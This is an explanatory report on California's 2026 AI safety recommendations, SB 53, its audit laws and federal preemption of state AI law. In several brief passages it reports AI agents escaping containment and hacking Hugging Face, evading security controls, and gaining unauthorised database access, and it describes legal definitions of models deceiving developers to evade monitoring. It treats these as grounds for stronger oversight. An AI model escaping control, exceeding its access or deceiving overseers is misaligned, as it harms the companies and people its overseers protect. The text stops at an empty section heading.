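# California's 2026 AI safety recommendations, federal oversight and the preemption of state AI laws

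## How federal law can displace state AI law

On 18 November 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, released recommendations for stricter state control of artificial intelligence. They call for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and state powers to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap AI that designs its own successors. Newsom said in his press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that President Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves". He also asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

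"Floor" and "ceiling" are terms from the law of preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. The Trump administration has spent the past year trying to displace state AI laws, so far without an act of Congress to support it. If California enacted all of the November recommendations, a federal statute could still displace the resulting laws, but a presidential order alone could not.

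Frontier models are AI models at the leading edge of capability. Legislators usually define them by the computing power used to train them, since developers can count computation more easily than they can measure capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study meant to guide the state's lawmakers, describes both the promise of such models for science and productivity and "substantial risks" that could reach well beyond California.

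In its press release, California defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. The words "without human input" seem to exclude cases where engineers have an AI system write code for the next model but still decide what to build. Elsewhere in the release, the Governor used the term more loosely, for companies' use of AI to create new models in a self-sustaining loop. Researchers have not settled how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development, a question Krystal Jackson raises in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Any statute that caps RSI will have to make that distinction in terms that a company can apply to its own laboratory.

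### Why states can regulate AI companies at all

An American state needs no special grant of authority to regulate an AI developer because states hold a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power. The federal government has no such general power, so each federal law must rest on a power granted by the Constitution, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce.

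When valid federal and state laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it. Congress decides how far each federal law reaches, and the Supreme Court treats Congress's purpose as the "ultimate touchstone" in these cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023).

In areas that states have traditionally governed, the Supreme Court has often applied a presumption against preemption, which means it assumes that Congress did not displace state law unless that was its clear and manifest purpose. States cannot rely heavily on this presumption. The Congressional Research Service lists seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 in which the Court found preemption without relying on it. After a 2016 ruling, several federal appeals courts stopped applying the presumption to statutes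 that contain an explicit preemption clause, though one court kept it for areas of traditional state regulation. A federal AI statute written to override state law would very probably contain such a clause, so the presumption might be weakest when states most needed it.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in a statute. The federal meat inspection law, for example, bars states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this law preempted California slaughterhouse rules that went further than the federal ones. A slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets of rules, but under this wording an additional state requirement is enough for preemption. A state rule that mirrors the federal one is safer. The Court has read two other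 statutes with similar language to allow parallel state requirements, and to let states give injured people a right to damages that federal law does not offer.

Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has written no such clause or the clause does not cover the state law in question. This implied preemption has two main forms.

Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left no room for state law. Within such a field, even a state rule that agrees with federal law is preempted. Nuclear safety is one such field, but the Supreme Court has limited its scope. In 1983 it upheld a California statute that barred new nuclear plants until a state agency determined that there was adequate storage and disposal for spent fuel. The Court rejected the utilities' argument that only the federal government could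 regulate nuclear matters, because Congress had left states free to regulate for reasons other than radiation safety, and California was acting on concerns about electricity supply and the economics of the plants. The following year the Court let stand a punitive damages award against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's plutonium contamination. It has also said that a federal scheme does not occupy a field merely because it is detailed.

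Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal ones, most clearly when a company cannot obey both. The Court has given a hypothetical example in which federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and state law forbids the sale of those with less than 8%, so no seller can lawfully sell any avocado. A real example involves generic drugs, which federal law requires to carry the same label as the brand-name version. Patients sued generic makers under state law for failing to add warnings, and in 2011 and 2013 the Court held that the makers could not satisfy both duties, even though they could have asked the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new label or stopped selling the drug. Brand-name manufacturers, who may strengthen their labels on their own initiative, lost when they tried the same defence.

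Federal law can also displace a state law that obstructs what Congress wanted, even when it is possible to obey both. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among several restraint systems, partly to hold down costs and to let the public get used to airbags. A state-law duty to install airbags would have removed that choice, so the Court rejected the claim. In 2011 it allowed a similar suit over rear seatbelts. A federal rule had again left manufacturers a choice, but the Court decided that preserving the choice was not a significant federal objective.

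The two car cases show how much obstacle preemption depends on a judge's reading of federal purposes, and some justices dislike the doctrine for that reason. Clarence Thomas rejects it outright, and Neil Gorsuch has joined his call to abandon it. Their view was still a minority one when the Congressional Research Service surveyed the cases in 2023.

### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 30 days, and California requires a report within 15. Under a floor, the developer must report to California by day 15 and also meet the federal deadline of day 30. Under a ceiling, California's deadline no longer applies, and the developer has until day 30.

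The federal 30-day deadline is a ceiling only if the text Congress enacts makes it one, or if a court concludes that Congress meant 30 days to be the strictest deadline any government could set. A developer that reports to both governments on day 10 has obeyed both laws, so a court could not call compliance impossible. If California allowed 45 days, the developer would still have to meet the federal deadline of day 30, whether or not that deadline was a ceiling. Congress could also forbid state reporting rules without creating a federal duty, which would leave the developer with no reporting deadline.

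Existing statutes use both designs. The federal law on electronic money transfers sets a floor, since it allows state laws that protect consumers better. Under the federal car safety law, a state standard must be identical to any federal standard on the same point, so the federal standard is both floor and ceiling.

A savings clause is a provision in a federal statute that lists the state laws it leaves in force. The federal law on releases of hazardous substances, for example, preserves states' power to impose additional liability or requirements. Other clauses preserve existing legal remedies or provide that a company can be liable under state law even if it complies with federal law. The effect of a savings clause depends on its specific words, according to a guide to preemption from Duke University (2022). These clauses also protect less than they seem to. The car safety law in the airbag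 case had a savings clause for liability under common law (the law that judges develop case by case, including most negligence claims). The Court relied on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt the airbag claim, but then held that the statute and its regulations preempted the claim by implication. Drafters who want state AI laws to survive therefore have to consider what a court might infer from the rest of the statute as well as what the clause covers.

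### What a president can do without Congress

The main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In an executive order, the president can tell federal officials which state laws to oppose, but the order does not repeal those laws or excuse a company from obeying them. A federal preference for a different policy does not displace state law, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. State laws remain in force until a court blocks them, as lawyers noted about the December 2025 order in Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*.

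A policy statement is a weak basis for preemption for a similar reason. An agency uses one to announce how it reads the law it already administers, which does not create new law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a statement under which some state AI laws would be preempted by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A court could still agree with the commission's reading, but then the preemption would come from the underlying statute. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have doubted whether a federal agency's policy can be a basis for preemption at all.

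The executive branch can still sue states over their AI laws. The December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to do that, but lawyers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that an executive order does not give the government grounds to sue. The department has to base its claim on the Constitution or an existing statute.

The federal government can also discourage state AI laws by attaching conditions to federal money. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, described how the order directs agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state either having no AI law of the kind the order disfavours or signing a binding agreement. A state that refuses the condition keeps its law but may lose the grant. In *AI Executive Order Presentation*, Sehgal (2026)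 advised Vermont legislators that agencies' authority to withhold funds varies by program and was unclear even for the broadband money that the order singles out.

The strongest tool is a binding regulation. As Sehgal told the legislators, "An EO cannot directly preempt a state law, but a federal regulation can." The airbag case depended on such a regulation, which the Department of Transportation had issued under the car safety statute. An agency can make rules of this kind only where Congress has given it the power. Congress passed the main federal statute on food and drugs in 1938, and the FDA estimates that the products it oversees account for about 21 cents of every dollar US consumers spend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026). Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI. Mondaq's *White House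 Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* treats it as a foundational principle that Congress must generally have legislated in an area before federal law can preempt state law there.

The remaining argument is constitutional and needs no federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long held that this implies a limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. A California law that required safety tests only of models from other states would be easy to challenge on this ground. Jed Stiglitz, who directs the Center for Law and AI at Cornell University, told Axios, in *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), that the core of the argument requires such discrimination, meaning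 laws designed to favour in-state companies over outsiders. Sehgal thought the doctrine probably does not bar state AI laws, because they do not seem to discriminate on purpose. The claim of undue burden is harder to dismiss. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the Supreme Court has increasingly recognised in recent decisions that modern platforms can tailor their products to each state's rules, which makes a patchwork of laws look less burdensome. That reasoning applies better to a chatbot's settings than to the training of a frontier model, which a developer does once for all fifty states.

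## What California already requires of AI developers

The November recommendations would strengthen Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law that makes large AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 does not require a model to pass any safety test before release. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, adds that the bill carried larger penalties than SB 53 and would have required developers to take steps against others misusing their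 models. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

In September 2024, after the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI scholars, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Swift (2025) reported in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models* that the group set out eight principles and found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development. The group wanted companies to disclose more about model design and training, and saw a need for independent assessment of the harm a model could do. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi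 and colleagues (2026) describe the group's "trust but verify" approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

Wiener's SB 53 put much of this approach into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to testing their models and adopting safety protocols. A State Senate press release from Wiener presented the bill as a way to codify those commitments and hold every company to the same standard.

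### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot easily stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, even if it never releases it.

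A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has some duties under SB 53, but not the heaviest ones. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

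The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes, but only the Legislature can change the definitions. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this arrangement as a model for Congress because such a law can go out of date. The group added that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can fix the problem more easily than Congress could.

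Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
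- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover a chatbot that harms users one at a time, however many it harms. It also excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price, because the Act does not count it as property damage. Risks from lawful federal government activity are excluded too.

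### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it uses outside parties to assess the risk and the safeguards. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the developer's response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

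The Legislature let developers decide the content of these answers. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures. A company could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply. But a company that breaks its published framework violates state law, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. It may revise those promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

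When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer must include basic information such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though this requirement does not oblige it to use any. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

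These reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries.

SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation, even if it proves wrong.

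### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

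In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the public broadcaster KQED that it was "the first very big example" of an AI system escaping in this way. Pho reported that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An escape like this can fall outside the Act if nobody is hurt, even if it is a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

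Part of this gap came from late amendments. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and that the late amendments limited the reporting of hacking incidents to cases of physical harm. The Act's whistleblower chapter still reflects a broader rule, since its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that damages property. Wiener told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. OpenAI also now wants a stronger law, and said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

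The state may learn little even from an incident that qualifies. The reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year.

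### Whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, and can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. They must share these reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

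An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger is not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit, too, to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place, still protects other employees who report legal violations.

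Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement that the law forbids, or does not follow its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and publish transparency reports.

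### Complying through a federal standard

SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Office of Emergency Services has designated as a substitute. The Office may designate a document only if it is aimed at catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document does not have to require reports to California. A developer must declare to the Office that it intends to follow the federal requirements instead.

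Developers could use this route without Congress passing a law, because guidance documents qualify. California could make voluntary federal guidance binding, since a developer that opts in and then ignores the guidance violates state law. But a federal standard with a 30-day deadline might not qualify, because California allows only 15 days.

The provision covers only incident reporting, so a strict federal testing regime would not excuse a company from publishing a framework under SB 53 unless federal law preempted that duty. California also keeps control of the arrangement, since the Office may decline to designate a federal standard and must withdraw a designation if the standard no longer meets the conditions.

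The Act has two further clauses on federal power. Under the first, the Act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which the Supremacy Clause already ensures. Under the second, a frontier developer follows its contract with a federal agency where the contract strictly conflicts with the Act. An agency could therefore free an AI supplier from a particular disclosure without Congress or a court, but only by writing the conflicting term into their contract. If a court struck down one of the Act's duties, a separate severability clause would keep the rest in force.

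### The audit laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the outside auditors of AI systems but do not require independent audits. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the official announcement said the laws established first-in-the-nation standards for third-party audits. Two months before the signing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzed a draft of that bill and noted that California had no independent audit requirement for AI, despite several attempts to pass one.

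Under SB 813, the state will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, meaning that they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, although Newsom has since ordered state agencies to move faster. An organization may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

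No developer has to hire one of these organizations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main incentive to hire one is legal. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that the developer was audited to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The developer could use a good audit to argue that it took care.

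The more ambitious draft that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum compliance standard for AI systems and a more demanding safety standard. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, and several AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. The Legislature then dropped the commission, and the Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0. California will now decide who is qualified to judge AI models, but has not set a required level of safety for them.

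AB 1405 is binding on auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count, since the developer is legally required to follow it. A test of whether a model can help build a bioweapon might not count if no state law requires the test.

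Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the enacted law only bars them from seeking one during the audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Certified accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's rules.

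Neither law gives an auditor a right to see a company's information. Under AB 1405, the auditor must record material gaps in its access to information in a report to the company, which does not have to publish it. Some developers have proposed stronger requirements. The Assembly committee quoted a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties and a government power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to a company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and have them publish a review.

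### The Carnegie study

In November 2026 Singer and colleagues called SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They wrote that in the year after it passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, so risks that had been hypothetical were now documented. They still defended the law's basic design, mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because acting too early could lock in rules that do not work and waiting too long could leave the public exposed.

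Their support carries less weight than an outsider's would. Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had also worked on the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify". Another writer, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates. The study's criticisms are therefore more informative than its praise.

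Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen model evaluation, and the audit laws are a start. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, but the Hugging Face case suggests this is not happening. Officials will need to settle some of the remaining problems, including how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports deserve attention first. Singer and colleagues argue that choices made now will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

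Their other concern is recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research and development. SB 53 doesn't mention it, and most of that work would happen inside a company before any release, when no transparency report is due. The state would have to rely on the company's published framework and confidential summaries of its risk assessments. Even if those summaries described a system designing its successor, SB 53 would give the state no power to stop it.

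## California's November 2026 recommendations

Newsom commissioned the November recommendations on 18 September 2026, nine days after he signed the two audit laws. He gave his reasons in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. People had apparently tried to use AI products to create biological weapons. AI agents had got past their makers' security controls and hacked other companies, sometimes going unnoticed for months. Some AI company leaders were also inviting stricter rules.

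Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency, which also administers the audit laws, whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. The changes would:

- place independent verification organizations, the auditors that California will designate under SB 813, inside the laboratories of every large frontier developer to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- have someone independent verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce;
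- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and have an independent verification organization keep checking that it works;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which a company loses control of a model, among them the incidents that large developers had recently reported.

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch came from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Agency had a little over eight weeks, until 16 November, to consult the state's Office of Emergency Services and national experts and send Newsom its advice.

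Newsom also sped up the implementation of the audit laws. The Agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and finish preparing the auditor registry under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. A governor can set deadlines for state agencies, but the four changes would normally need legislation because they would put new duties on private companies.

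Four outside experts advised the Agency:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who became the first Chief Digital Officer at the White House;
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI;
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who ran the White House science office under President Biden;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body.

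The Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Agency backed some version of all four changes. It also made two larger proposals that Newsom had not asked about: safety standards written by the state and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

### Safety standards written by the state

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and then has to follow it. The Agency wants the state to set baseline standards that companies must meet, with private auditors checking whether they comply. Newsom's order had suggested checking companies' filings against standards that a verification organization considered adequate, which would have let private auditors decide how much safety was enough.

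AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, particularly liked this combination, according to the Governor of California's collection of responses to the report, *What they are saying* (2026). The standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). California would therefore not have to write everything from scratch, and a company could reuse some of the work it does for other governments.

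It is less clear which companies the standards would bind. In the California Governor's press release, they apply to "all AI companies". Read literally, that includes a ten-person start-up selling a scheduling tool built on another company's model. But the Agency also wants to change who counts as a large frontier developer, which would be pointless if every company had the same duties. According to AVERI, a company that invests heavily in AI research and development would count as one whatever its revenue.

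A company with $100 million in revenue that spends $3 billion of its investors' money on building a frontier model would be exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties today, because the threshold is $500 million in revenue. Under the Agency's proposal, its spending could make it subject to them. Spending seems a better test of danger than revenue, since a company can build a very capable model before it has sold anything.

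The Legislature would still need to choose a body to write the standards and revise them as models change. A standard could require a company to protect its model weights against a certain class of thief, or limit how much a model may help someone who wants to make a pathogen. The Legislature rejected one such body only months ago, when it removed the proposed commission from SB 813.

### Testing by outside auditors

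The Agency recommends independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. The new duty would also start before a model's release, so an auditor working inside a laboratory could test a half-trained model or one the company uses only internally. SB 53 requires no public report on either.

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, welcomed the call for "mandatory embedded evaluators" and for a state power to require corrective action. With that power, officials could require a company to fix a problem an auditor had found. Legislators would have to specify in statute whether the company could release the model in the meantime.

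California would license the auditors, and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that independence is difficult because auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. Lost Coast Outpost reported that, to address this, the Agency suggested California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies.

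Anthropic suggested a different remedy in a letter to Newsom on 15 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that the company wants developers to pay into a state-run fund that would pay the auditors. The two ideas could work together. Having the state assign auditors would prevent a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one, and paying them from a fund would prevent the company from bargaining over the fee.

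Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, was encouraged that the Agency had expressly left the Legislature to decide who pays the auditors and who selects them. But these two decisions probably matter most for the auditors' independence, and AI companies will have a strong interest in both.

The Agency also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service meant to widen access to AI. The surcharge would give CalCompute a steady income but make each audit more expensive.

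A more immediate problem is that California has not designated any verification organizations and cannot do so until the Agency publishes its criteria. If the Legislature made testing compulsory before then, developers would have no licensed auditor to hire. Even afterwards, auditors will have to compete with the laboratories for staff who understand frontier models well enough to test them.

### Faster and wider incident reports

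Developers would have 48 hours to report most critical safety incidents, down from 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). They would have 24 hours to report an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Agency also wants companies to report more kinds of incidents. Newsom had asked for a definition that would cover the loss-of-control incidents of the previous months. The best known was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which California said did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the definition Newsom requested, a company would have to report such an escape even if nobody was hurt.

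The shorter deadline would make less difference when a company is slow to notice an incident. If an AI agent broke out of a test on 1 March and engineers found out on 1 May, SB 53 would require a report by 16 May, because its 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A 48-hour deadline would move that to 3 May, but the state would still have known nothing for two months. Auditors inside the laboratory might have noticed the escape sooner, so the reporting rule's effectiveness depends partly on the testing rule.

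Two days is also very little time to investigate. By then, a company may know that an agent reached an outside system, but not how it got there or what it did. Legislators may have to accept a brief first notice followed by a fuller report.

Bullock thought the proposals on incident reporting were close to what he would have recommended, but said a lot would depend on the bill's wording. For example, SB 53's existing 24-hour deadline applies even if only one person is in imminent danger, whereas a "catastrophic risk" under the Act means mass casualties or enormous damage. If the Legislature used that term for the proposed 24-hour rule and dropped the existing one, a company could take longer than it can now to report a danger to a handful of people.

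A 48-hour deadline would also make it harder for developers to use SB 53's option of reporting under a federal standard instead. A federal standard with a 15-day deadline could qualify today, but it probably wouldn't if California required reports within 48 hours.

The Agency would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would protect, for example, a contractor who tests a laboratory's models and sees that the laboratory has hidden the results. It would not by itself protect the engineers on other teams whom SB 53 leaves out.

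### Emergency shutdown

Newsom had asked about making companies build a kill switch, but not about who could force them to use it. The Agency recommends that developers prepare protocols for containing and shutting down their models, that these protocols be verified, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reported that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

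Newsweek reported that the Agency described several layers of intervention, so the term "kill switch" is somewhat misleading. Anthropic had argued for something similar in its October letter. It agreed that every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower measures, such as stopping a single AI agent or cutting off one customer.

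The case for narrower measures is strong. If one customer is using a model to attack banks, a full shutdown would also cut off every hospital and business that relies on the same model. Officials might hesitate to act if a shutdown were their only option. If they could cut off just the one customer, they could act much more readily, and on weaker evidence.

A shutdown order also works only on the copies of a model its developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights, or a thief has copied them, the model can run on computers the developer cannot reach. California would have to prevent harm from those copies earlier, through its standards for testing and security.

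Companies and officials also differ over who should make the decision. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to send their findings to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that seemed likely to cause a catastrophe soon. The court's order could cover the model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI sent Newsom recommendations on 20 October. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models. As Newsom summarized it, the Agency's proposal would give the power to the state. He did not mention a court.

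Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies against a mistaken or politically motivated order, which could cost a developer a lot of money and disrupt its customers. But a hearing takes time, and an AI agent that is breaking into other systems can do most of its damage within hours. The Legislature could let an official order a short pause and require a judge to approve anything longer.

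Critics also doubt that the power would work in practice. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for corporate risk managers, argues that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is harder to establish what evidence would trigger one, who would have authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

The Agency's answer to the last of these is reasonable. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down. Bullock had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by the Agency's account of how emergency powers should work. The trigger for those powers is still the hardest part to put into law. A company that asks for six more hours to investigate has not clearly refused to act, so a statute would have to tell officials how long to wait.

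Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared kill switches to the fire extinguishers businesses must keep. The comparison is fair for the duty to build a kill switch, but it fits the state's new power less well. A shop owner normally decides when to use an extinguisher, whereas California could order an AI company to shut down a model the company thought was safe.

### A cap on recursive self-improvement

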